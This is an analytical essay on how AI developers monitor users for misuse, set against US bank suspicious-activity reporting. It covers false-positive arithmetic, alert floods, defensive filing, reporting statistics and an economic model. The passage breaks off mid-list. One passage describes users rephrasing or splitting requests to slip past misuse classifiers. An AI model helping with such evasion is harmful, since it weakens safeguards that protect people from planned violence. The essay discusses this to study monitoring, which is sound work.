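# Alert floods and defensive reporting in the misuse monitoring of AI models

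## How misuse monitoring works and why most alerts are false

Misuse monitoring is how an AI developer tries to find people who use its models to cause or plan harm. Software scans conversations and account behaviour, staff review some of what it flags, and the developer may then ban a user or, in a few cases, tell the police.

Banks have run a similar system for decades. Laws against money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as legitimate income, require them to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to a financial intelligence unit, the public body that receives and analyses such reports. In the United States that body is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. Most of the banks' alerts concern nothing criminal, banks file some reports mainly to protect themselves, and criminals learn the rules and work around them. AI developers face some of the same pressures,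 but it is an open question whether their monitoring is failing, or will fail, in the same ways.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call AI misuse monitoring "a nascent field" and compare it with four older ones. Cybersecurity teams combine automated tools with manual hunting for intruders. Social media platforms use detection software, crowd workers and internal teams to find harassment and illegal content. Financial institutions analyse customers and transactions, and are legally required to report anomalies. Most leading DNA synthesis companies screen orders against lists of prohibited pathogens, and people have to check the results because the software also flags near matches. In all four fields, people review cases after software has done the first check. The paper compares methods but not how often the alerts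 in these fields are correct, and banking is the most instructive field on that question.

### From scan to police report

In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, Anthropic contacted the authorities, and officers arrested her on a written-threats charge. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a conversation can be used for purposes far from its original one. The user writes to get an answer, but monitoring software scans the same words for risk, a reviewer reads them to decide whether to tell someone, and a prosecutor may use them as evidence.

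A bank alert goes through much the same steps as a misuse alert on an AI model. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual US bank examiners use, sets out the steps for banks, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps for ChatGPT.

| Step | Bank in the United States | AI developer (OpenAI's account) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan | Rules and adaptive models check deposits, withdrawals and transfers | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools check content and behaviour |
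| Alert | A transaction meets a rule or departs from the customer's usual pattern | A conversation or account shows signals of a policy violation or of harm |
| Human review | Staff research the customer; a person or committee decides whether to report | Trained staff read the conversation in context, then dismiss it, act on it or escalate it |
| Action on the account | The bank decides whether to keep or close it | Restriction or ban; the user can appeal |
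| Report to an authority | Suspicious activity report (SAR) to FinCEN; mandatory, normally within 30 days of finding the activity suspicious | Police referral; voluntary, when the risk to others is "imminent and credible" |
| Use by the authority | Law enforcement investigates if it sees reason to | Police may intervene, and the conversation may become evidence |

A classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or an account for signs of a given kind of misuse. Running a large model over every conversation is expensive, so developers can have a small one read everything and pass only the uncertain cases to a larger one, as Shah and colleagues describe. Human reviewers come last because they are the slowest, though they may also be harder to fool.

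An alert at this stage only marks activity for review. A house sale or an inheritance can set off a bank's software because the sum is unusual for that customer, and the 30-day deadline starts only once a review has found the activity suspicious. OpenAI uses human reviewers for a similar reason, saying that software can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. Its sanctions range from warnings and limits on sharing to bans, and it promises to reverse a decision when an appeal succeeds (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026).

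The two chains differ most at the reporting step. A US bank must file a report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. It need not establish what the crime was, since investigating is law enforcement's job. An AI developer that finds a threat of violence mostly decides for itself whether to report it. US law allows communications providers to disclose information in an emergency but does not require it. When Cheon and colleagues compared the public policies of six US companies, only OpenAI stated that humans decide whether to refer a case to the police, and none disclosed which specific facts determine the decision.

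### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Monitoring can produce false positives, which are alerts or reports about something harmless, and false negatives, which are harmful cases that raise no alert. Precision is the share of alerts or reports that concern real harm, and it determines how many harmless cases a reviewer has to read for each harmful one. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

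Bayes' rule gives the relation. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the scan flags) and f for the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Then:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator counts harmful cases that are flagged, and the denominator adds the harmless cases that are flagged. When harm is very rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so the share of alerts that are real depends on how f compares with b × d. For half of all alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate.

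People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson was writing about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagines a small network that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in about ten records. Even if the software catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of its alarms false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". That remark was based on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships,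 which suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments on computer security staff, so the exact point at which they would lose faith is a guess, but it seems hard to dispute that more false alarms would reduce their trust.

False-positive rates for bank alarms are in the same range. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, report that over 98% of these alarms can be false positives. They blame the fixed rules in traditional systems, which are easy to understand but inefficient. The figure comes from a single source they cite and describes how high the rate can get, not the average. In their formal set-up, a true alarm is one that the bank should report, and a reportable transaction need not be criminal. Although a bank can count the alarms its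 own officers dismiss, it can seldom count how many of the rest led to a criminal.

### A hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, one in a million of whom is planning serious violence, and a classifier flags 95% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. Nobody has measured the real share of users planning violence, and 95% is generous because almost everyone planning an attack would have to give some sign of it to the chatbot.

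One in a million of 1.2 billion users is 1,200 people. The classifier flags 1,140 of them and misses 60. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining users, or about 1.2 million people, so roughly one flag in 1,050 concerns a real plan. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag, one week's flags take about 200,000 hours to review, which is a week's work for about 5,000 people.

This would be a decent classifier, since a flagged user is about 950 times as likely to be planning violence as a user picked at random. But so few users plan violence that almost all flags would still be false. Making the classifier more sensitive would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only 60 true flags to 1.2 million false ones. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would help much more, raising precision to about one in 106 and eliminating nine-tenths of the reviewing.

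Developers can also add a second review. If we assume that it keeps 90% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones, 1,026 true flags and about 12,000 false ones remain, a precision of about 8%. By this point, the process has missed 174 of the original 1,200 people. If the company reported everyone who remained, police would receive about 13,000 reports a week, and about twelve in thirteen would concern people who were planning nothing.

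The second step works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A violent chapter of a novel may mislead a classifier and then a hurried human for the same reason. Shah and colleagues recommend combining techniques because their failures overlap only in part, but they add that researchers had not yet quantified the benefit.

The example is also about as hard as monitoring gets, because much misuse is far more common than plans for violence. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, under policies that cover much more than violence, including the countries where people may use its products. For common kinds of misuse, an equally accurate monitor would produce a smaller share of false alerts. Money laundering probably falls somewhere between the two in frequency. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a United Nations estimate that puts it at 2.1–4%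 of the world economy. This is a share of money, not of transactions, but it suggests that banks are searching for something much less rare than one in a million. They are still overwhelmed by false alarms.

Good test scores are weak evidence that a developer has escaped the problem. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark built to study it. One part of their test set, on AI agents that carry out tasks for users, has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 benign ones. The hypothetical classifier above would reach a precision of 99.9% on such an even mix, but less than 0.1% on the hypothetical chatbot. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that shift with the share of harmful cases, and instead measure how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10%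 of harmless transcripts. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but as an operating rule for a service with 1.2 billion users, it would allow up to 120 million false flags a week.

### Floods, defensive reports and adaptation

Misuse monitoring can fail in three ways that are better kept separate than grouped as "too many false positives", because they have different causes and fixing one can make another worse.

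An alert flood occurs when the people who must judge alerts or reports receive more than they can examine properly. The 1.2 million weekly flags in the example would flood a company unless it hired thousands of reviewers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents with advanced AI models, warns that this leads to "alert fatigue", where operators come to treat each alert as a probable false alarm. It proposes grading alerts from "gentle" to "code red". Grading helps only if the grades distinguish true cases from false alarms better than chance, since otherwise the true cases remain spread through the pile much as before.

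The flood can also reach the authorities, even when the company copes with its own alerts. Sometimes the cause is arithmetic, as with the 13,000 weekly reports above. Sometimes it is defensive reporting, which means filing a report mainly to avoid blame or a penalty for not filing, rather than because the filer thinks it useful. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, complained in a 2004 speech of "defensive filing" by banks, whose reports were arriving "in ever increasing numbers". Fox nonetheless called the attitude behind the practice justified, according to the trade-press brief *Fox tackles SAR proliferation*. Fox defined defensive filing as reporting activity "that really is not suspicious". The filer's motive seems a better test than whether the activity was suspicious, since a bank can be honestly mistaken about a harmless customer. More training might correct that mistake, but it will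 do little for an officer who already doubts that the report is worth sending.

A company with too many alerts will be tempted to pass doubtful cases to the police. That relieves its own reviewers but leaves the police with too many reports. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces the work for both, but more cases of misuse are missed.

Offenders can also lower the detection rate by adapting. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so some launderers split their money into smaller sums. A user who has learned what triggers a classifier can likewise rephrase a request or divide it into innocent-looking parts. Suppose that people planning violence did this well enough to cut detection in the example from 95% to 50%. The classifier would flag 600 of them instead of 1,140, but it would still flag 1.2 million harmless users, who have no reason to change how they write. The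 total number of alerts would barely change, so it would not reveal the drop in detection.

### Why useless reports stay out of sight

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. After an attack, investigators can search old records for the attacker's name. If they find an alert that the company did not report, that becomes public knowledge.

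A useless report leaves no such trail, because no event follows it that would give anyone a reason to go back and look. Proving it useless would also be hard, since the absence of an arrest might mean that the customer was innocent, that the police never read the report, or that they read it and lacked evidence. Secrecy makes this worse in banking, where US law forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported. Those customers therefore cannot complain of a mistake, and Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally hear little back about the reports they file. None of the six AI companies that Cheon and colleagues studied says whether it notifies users after a referral. The same paper cites the scholar Christakis as observing that the volumes and error rates of such referrals are largely undisclosed.

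A report can become visible when the authorities act on it, as the Florida arrest shows. But nobody can observe whether the woman would have attacked the sheriff's office without the arrest, so it is unclear whether the report was useful.

Whoever decides a doubtful case is therefore much more likely to be found out for failing to report than for reporting unnecessarily, and economists have built a formal model of how this affects reporting. US law pushes banks further towards filing by shielding them from civil liability for the reports they make. But the FFIEC manual acknowledges that the decision to file is "an inherently subjective judgment", and tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its own procedures and decided against a report, unless the failure is "significant" or there is evidence of bad faith. This may not reassure compliance officers much, since it may take a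 crime to reveal that a failure was significant.

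## Suspicious activity reports in the United States

For its first two decades, the US reporting system relied mainly on transaction amounts rather than suspicion. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 directed the Treasury to collect reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement, and in 1972 the Treasury chose cash transactions above $10,000. Banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on each of these, whether or not they suspect the customer of a crime. The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the equivalent sum in 2023 would have been about $72,880.

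Congress authorised suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 1992, and banks began filing them in 1996. Deciding whether to file one requires judgement, and the legal test is wider than the word "suspicious" suggests. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) explains that a bank may have to report a transaction because it is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required many more kinds of financial company to run anti-money-laundering programmes, and the duty to file SARs spread to securities brokers and others.

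Once banks were reporting suspicious cash in SARs, the Treasury could have cut back the CTR requirement but changed it little. In 1994 Congress ordered exemptions for some customers to reduce the number of CTRs. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use these exemptions, because exempting a customer takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing the reports. They therefore file reports that the law would let them skip, even on customers they consider harmless.

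### Fines for missing reports, none for useless ones

In 2004 US authorities fined Riggs Bank $25 million, largely for failing to monitor and report suspicious transactions in the accounts of foreign embassies and officials. The same year AmSouth Bank paid $50 million after it failed to report a fraud that two men had run through accounts there. William Fox, FinCEN's director, complained of defensive filing that year.

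The fines have since grown. FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty against TD Bank in October 2024 accounts for almost all the civil penalties in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). TD Bank had left most of its transactions outside automated monitoring for years, a much bigger failure than one missed report. But AmSouth's trouble began with a single fraud, and a compliance officer with a doubtful case cannot know whether it might later turn out to be one missed report or part of a larger failure.

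Banks face no comparable penalty for a needless report. The law that shields them from civil liability covers voluntary reports as well as mandatory ones, so a bank that reports a customer on thin grounds has little to fear from that customer. Greg Baer, who headed a bank trade association, told Congress that "defensive" SARs protect bank examiners as well as banks if a customer later proves to be a criminal. Baer (2017) argued that examiners can check a bank's written procedures and count its SARs, but nobody measures whether the bank gives law enforcement valuable intelligence. Baer was speaking for the banks that pay for the system, but his point about measurement does not depend on that interest.

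### From 62,000 reports to 4.8 million

Banks filed about 62,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, when the requirement was in force for nine months. By 2017 the yearly total for all institutions was almost two million. FinCEN counted 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The number of currency transaction reports has grown much more slowly, from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 21.5 million in fiscal 2025.

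Part of the growth in SARs comes from the longer list of companies that must file. But the total for banks alone has also risen steeply. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the number from banks, savings associations and credit unions at 2.193 million in calendar 2025, about 35 times the 1996 figure. (Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm, gives 4.105 million for all filers. That is well below FinCEN's 4.8 million, and the three-month difference between the calendar and fiscal years is too short to explain the gap. Both counts are rising.)

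We can't tell from volume alone how much of this is defensive, because fraud may have grown and software notices patterns that a bank clerk would miss. But the contrast with CTRs suggests that some of it is. A fixed rule determines how many CTRs a bank files, and inflation has gradually raised that number, whereas the number of SARs depends much more on how nervous the person deciding whether to file is.

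### The Bank Policy Institute survey

The most quoted figures on what happens to alerts and SARs come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. Nineteen of the institute's members took part, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people on this work and related compliance, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

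Banks that track inquiries from law enforcement reported that a median of 4% of their SARs led to an inquiry. For CTRs the average was 0.44%. The 4% figure is often repeated without its qualifications. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reported that agencies "followed up on only 4% of the SARs", as if the survey had traced all 640,000. The median is the rate at the middle bank among those that keep records. If one very large bank had a rate of 15%, the share for all SARs could be well above 4% without changing the median.

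Inquiries are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Investigators can take an account number from a SAR in FinCEN's database without ever contacting the bank, which would then count the report as ignored. They may also contact a bank about a SAR that leads nowhere. The first error is probably more common because reading a SAR is much easier than making an inquiry, so the 4% figure most likely understates use.

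The institute had an interest in a low follow-up rate, because its members would save money if the government asked for fewer reports. It presented the survey as a way to help reform an "outdated and misaligned" regime. This interest gives little reason to doubt the counts of alerts and SARs, which banks need for their own management. The follow-up rate is less reliable because it depends on which banks keep such records and what they treat as an inquiry. The sample also contains no small banks.

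Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a later survey by the institute, which found that a SAR takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate. The institute's figure is consistent with the earlier staffing numbers, since at that rate 640,000 SARs would occupy about 7,000 people full time. Much of the disagreement with FinCEN arises because banks count the work of reviewing alerts and investigating customers, most of which they must do before they know whether they will file. Once an officer has done that work, the extra time needed to file is probably closer to FinCEN's two hours, which is a small burden compared with a possible fine of millions.

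### How the standard for suspicion fell

In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes how banks came to report on ever weaker grounds. According to the group, banks design their monitoring largely to satisfy supervisors that they comply with the rules, so they add alerts for every published warning sign, including those that their own data show to be almost useless. When such an alert goes off, an investigator at the bank tries to establish that the transaction was legitimate. Often the investigator cannot fully do so, because the bank sees the payment but not the reason for it, and the bank then files a report.

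Over thousands of cases, this changes the test officers apply in practice from whether they have reason to suspect the customer to whether they can rule suspicion out. The group says that banks have gradually lowered their threshold for filing in this way, and that a defensive SAR may remove the bank's regulatory risk but is unlikely to help law enforcement.

Replacing the software does not necessarily undo the change. Banks often want a new monitoring system to catch everything that led to a SAR under the old one, a rule known in the industry as "no SAR left behind". The new system then has to flag the same activity that the bank used to report defensively. A machine-learning model trained on a bank's past SARs could have the same problem, since it would learn what the bank used to report, whether or not investigators found it useful. The group recommends deliberately giving up some past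 detections.

The Wolfsberg Group has the same interest as the Bank Policy Institute, and its account does not fully match the law. A bank that reports an unusual payment because it knows of no reasonable explanation may be following the legal test. Some complaints about defensive reporting are therefore complaints about how much the law requires. The group also writes that there is no reliable evidence that useful information grows in proportion to the number of reports. That is a fair point, but largely because hardly anyone collects such evidence, so its absence does not show that the extra reports are worthless.

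### Closing the accounts of whole groups

A bank can also avoid the problem by dropping the customers who cause it. Bankers call this de-risking when it affects a whole group, such as money-transfer businesses or charities that work in war zones. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate, blames severe penalties and high compliance costs for banks' withdrawal from regions and businesses that regulators classify as high risk.

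The survey of 19 banks suggests how many harmless customers such a policy could affect. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers high risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%, according to the Bank Policy Institute. These customers had presumably kept their accounts, so the figures do not measure de-risking. But a bank that closed every account in such a group would mostly be closing the accounts of people it had no grounds to report.

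De-risking may seem prudent to a bank but make monitoring worse, because someone who loses an account and turns to cash or a less careful company no longer appears in the bank's alerts. Counts of SARs also don't measure the harm to that person.

### Which cash reports investigators open

The best data on how law enforcement uses these reports are for currency transaction reports (CTRs). GAO combined FinCEN's records of who accessed CTRs with a survey of all 327 law enforcement agencies that can search the database directly, and 60% of them replied. Institutions filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014–2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's search portal in that period.

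The share of reports that agencies have accessed is not much higher for older reports, even though there has been more time to read them. By the end of 2023, agencies had accessed 7.6% of the 2014 reports.

Several federal agencies also access the data outside the portal, by downloading it into their own systems. When GAO added records from those systems for fiscal 2023 only, it counted about 4 million CTRs, less than 3% of the ten-year total. This percentage is lower because it covers one year of use rather than ten. The share accessed by any route over the decade must be at least 5.4%, and is probably a good deal higher.

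"Accessed" is also a loose term. One agency's system records an access whenever a user loads a page that contains information from the report, and portal users can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any. But they can also read parts of a CTR on the search results screen without leaving a record. GAO could not say whether the overcounting or the undercounting was larger, though officials at two agencies that use CTRs heavily said investigators would normally open a relevant report.

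With access rates this low, raising the $10,000 threshold looks like an obvious reform. A threshold that followed inflation would have removed at least 90% of CTRs in every year since 2014, and one of $20,000 would have removed 65% in 2023. But the size of a transaction turns out to be a poor guide to whether investigators will want the report, as GAO's breakdown of access in fiscal 2023 shows. (The shares leave out the FBI's internal system.)

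| Kind of CTR | Fiscal years of filing | Share accessed in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 2014–2023 | Just over 3.4% |
| Under $50,000 | 2014–2023 | About 2.2% |
| Involving a petrol station | 2014–2023 | 1.5% |
| Naming more than 50 people or businesses | 2014–2023 | 52.4% |
| From a bank or other depository institution | 2019–2023 | 2.7% |
| From a money services business | 2019–2023 | 9.8% |

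Reports with dozens of names probably come up so often because they match more searches, and some officials complained that these reports produce false matches. The difference between banks and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, is more informative, and it is much larger than the difference between big and small sums.

A higher threshold would therefore discard many reports that investigators open. Agencies accessed more CTRs of $20,000 or less than CTRs above that amount, because there are so many small ones. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators (IRS-CI) told GAO that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. The IRS (2026) has since reported that the median cash amounts on CTRs in IRS-CI investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543.

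It is still unclear how much investigators would lose. An estimated 76% of agencies in GAO's survey thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. But 90% also said they could have used SARs in place of CTRs, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. Agencies may have given both answers sincerely, since people seldom volunteer to give up information that is no burden to them.

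Exempting more low-risk businesses seems a better way to reduce the number of reports than raising the threshold. Officials from IRS-CI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations supported more exemptions, for example for well-established restaurants and petrol stations. This would work only if exempting a customer became easier than filing reports.

### What an unused report can still do

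GAO's 5.4% is a rate for CTRs and doesn't measure defensive reporting, although critics of SARs sometimes cite it as if it did. Banks file CTRs because of the amount involved, so the typical CTR concerns a lawful transaction, and investigators shouldn't be expected to open most of them. GAO's one comparison with SARs suggests that agencies use SARs more heavily. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year on SARs in 2019–2023, and agencies accessed such SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year in 2019–2022. Some of those were repeat visits or concerned older reports, so the share of these SARs that agencies opened is below one half, but it could still be far above the rate for CTRs.

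A reporting requirement can have an effect even when nobody opens the reports. Officials told GAO that criminals change how they handle cash to avoid currency transaction reports, often by splitting it up, which makes them easier to catch in other ways. Access records cannot measure this benefit because it comes from the rule and not from any particular report, and its size is hard to estimate.

Investigators also find reports useful when they don't start a case, because they can search the database once they have a suspect. According to the IRS, IRS-CI checked 94% of its fiscal 2025 cases against the database, and almost 89% of its investigations involved a main subject on whom an institution had filed a report. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches by all users that year.

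A SAR about a few unexplained deposits may look worthless when the bank files it, and a reviewer who read it that week might rightly put it aside. Two years later, a detective in another town could search for the customer's name and find an account that the suspect had concealed. The bank could not have known which weak report would matter. The example is plausible because about three-quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey rated unique account information a very important feature of CTRs.

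Most investigations can therefore use reports even if investigators use very few of those filed. According to FinCEN, 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's programme against organised drug crime had links to SARs or CTRs in fiscal 2025. The subjects appeared in 2,173 SARs and 2,262 CTRs, whereas institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs that year. Investigators emphasise the share of investigations linked to reports, while bankers emphasise how few reports are used.

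The investigators' numbers also have a weakness, since a report on a suspect may not have helped the case. People who run cash businesses or move large sums often have CTRs on file whether or not they commit crimes. The IRS also cites a 98% conviction rate in cases that used bank reports but gives no rate for similar cases that did not. Judging what the reports add would require knowing how many of those cases would have failed without them.

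Leads are a more demanding test, because there the report has to attract attention by itself. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of new IRS-CI investigations began with a report from a financial institution. SARs started about nine in ten of these, so they account for roughly 10% of all the agency's new investigations, and CTRs for about 1%. (The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the Act, gives 11.7% for SARs and 9.2% for CTRs. It seems to have taken the CTRs' share of the cases that began with a report for their share of all cases.)

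An alert flood does more harm to the second use, reading new SARs in the hope of finding a case. A database search takes little longer when the database doubles in size, though it may return more false matches. Reading twice as many reports takes about twice as long. IRS-CI leads or takes part in teams that review reports in 94 federal judicial districts. Split evenly among the districts, 4.8 million SARs a year would be about 1,000 per district per week. No team can investigate that many, so each has to choose, and reports filed out of caution make the choice harder. Some investigators share the bankers' frustration. A former IRS-CI agent, writing in Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, remembers that many SARs in the mid-2000s rested largely on cash activity, despite the effort bankers put into them.

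### The missing feedback

Banks could drop their least useful alerts if they knew which reports had helped, but they usually do not. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that FinCEN and law enforcement gave the industry some feedback, but not regularly or broadly. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) traced the problem to the agencies, which mostly do not record how they use the reports or whether a report contributed to an arrest or conviction, so FinCEN does not have this information to pass on.

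Congress had tried to fix this with a 2021 law that required the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly statistics on the use of bank reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies that the department contacted supplied those statistics. The department later surveyed its own agencies about what they could record and brought its statisticians into the work, and GAO closed both of its recommendations. In its note on the first, GAO says only that the department "may be able to" provide more statistics in future.

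Measuring how much bank reports help investigations is difficult, partly for practical reasons. An investigator may consult bank reports, tax records and an informant in the same week, and cannot easily tell which of them solved the case. Officials from four agencies told GAO that they do not mention currency transaction reports (CTRs) in court records or warrants, so later researchers cannot recover the information from the files. Only about 13% of agencies in the 2024 survey tracked their use of CTRs.

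FinCEN has instead surveyed users about their satisfaction, though people who find the database useless have little reason to respond. In fiscal 2025, 91% of respondents found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but only about 1,400 people replied. GAO had already criticised the 2018–2022 surveys, which had response rates of 2% to 10% and did not correct for who chose to answer.

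IRS-CI began a programme in March 2025 to give financial institutions feedback on their reports. The American Bankers Association also wants banks to be able to mark their highest-priority SARs. This would help review teams only if marking had some drawback or limit, since a nervous bank could otherwise mark every report.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and four other regulators published guidance on SARs in the form of four questions and answers. The aim, according to FinCEN, was to stop institutions from spending resources on work that gives law enforcement nothing it needs. FinCEN (2025) tells banks that:

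- A transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a CTR.
- After filing a SAR, a bank need not carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued.
- A bank need not file again on continuing activity every 90 days, though it may choose to keep to that timetable.
- A bank need not document a decision against filing. If it chooses to, a short statement will usually do.

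The first answer could affect a lot of work, because structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks in the 2018 survey that sorted their alerts by type. The answers on repeat filing correct a misunderstanding that had lasted for 25 years. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb", that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and banks gradually came to treat this as a requirement. A single customer could therefore generate about four SARs a year for the same behaviour, which is one reason not to treat 4.8 million SARs as 4.8 million suspects.

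The fourth answer addresses the incentive more directly. A bank that had to justify every decision not to file, but faced no questions when it filed, had one more reason to file. However, the guidance states that it changes no legal requirement, and it leaves the penalties for a missed report unchanged, so a cautious bank may well keep filing as before.

Rules proposed in 2026, which were not yet final in late October, go further. In April FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed that banks direct their resources towards higher-risk customers and activities, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. The main motive for defensive reporting would weaken if banks believed that one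 honest mistake would not bring a penalty, but they may want to see how supervisors react to an embarrassing miss before they believe it.

In September the regulators also clarified that a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a SAR, but may discuss the underlying transactions and ask where money came from or what a payment was for. This could prevent some needless SARs, because customers can often supply a reasonable explanation that the bank lacks.

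Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). GAO reported in 2020 that doubling both the CTR and SAR thresholds would have cut banks' CTRs by 65% in 2018 but their SARs by only 21%. FinCEN has renewed an order that lowers the CTR threshold for money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border. Until March 2027, they must file CTRs on cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000.

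The volume of reports shows no response to the October guidance so far, but it is too early to expect one. Fiscal 2025 ended nine days before the guidance came out. Forvis Mazars's calendar-year count, which rose by 7.99% to a record in 2025, includes less than three months under it. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* notes that FinCEN released its last annual review on April 16, 2026. FinCEN's figures for the first full year under the guidance will therefore probably not appear before spring 2027.

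A fall in SARs would be an improvement only if banks kept filing the useful ones. IRS-CI already counts how many of its investigations begin with a bank report. If that number held steady while SARs fell by a quarter, the reports banks stopped filing were probably not useful.

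## The crying wolf model of over-reporting

Soon after William Fox complained about defensive filing, Előd Takáts, an economist at Princeton, worked out when the fear of fines leads a bank to report too much. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presented the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement, and Takáts later published it in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* (Takáts, 2011). The title refers to the fable of the boy whom villagers stop believing because he has raised too many false alarms. The bank in the model raises false alarms without lying. It reports transactions that it thinks are probably harmless because missing a criminal one would cost it more than filing a report.

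### The players and the order of moves

The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transaction. The bank wants to keep its costs down. The government wants to reduce the harm from money laundering, after counting what both players spend on the search. They move in this order:

1. Chance decides whether the transaction is laundering. The probability that it is, α, is the base rate, and it is below one half.
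2. The bank decides whether to monitor, at a cost m. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is right with probability δ. Laundering produces a high signal with probability δ, and a legitimate transaction produces a low one with probability δ.
3. A bank that has monitored decides whether to report, at a cost c. A bank that has not monitored cannot report, because it lacks the details that a report requires.
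4. The government sees whether a report has arrived and chooses its investigation effort, I, which is the probability that it discovers the truth. Effort costs kI², so each further step towards certainty costs more than the last.
5. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. It never fines a bank for reporting a legitimate transaction.

(Takáts calls δ the "precision" of the signal. It measures how often the signal is right, which is different from the share of alerts that are real.)

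In this model, the government learns from a report only that the bank chose to send it. It cannot tell whether the bank saw a high or low signal, and nobody can reconstruct the signal afterwards. The government can therefore punish only a bad outcome, not poor judgement.

The government uses information to decide where to direct its effort. Suppose prosecuting a laundering case is worth V to society. (Takáts writes V as ρh, the harm done times the share of it that a prosecution recovers.) If the government thinks a transaction has probability q of being laundering, it chooses its effort I to maximise qIV − kI², which gives I = qV/2k. The optimal effort is proportional to q, so the government investigates hard only when it has reason to think a transaction is criminal.

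### Three outcomes

The bank cares about the expected fine for a missed case, which is the fine F times the probability that the government investigates an unreported transaction successfully. Call this X, and let p be the probability of a high signal, so that p = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ). The bank then has three sensible options, with these expected costs:

- Not monitoring costs αX.
- Monitoring and reporting only high signals costs m + pc + α(1 − δ)X.
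- Monitoring and reporting everything costs m + c.

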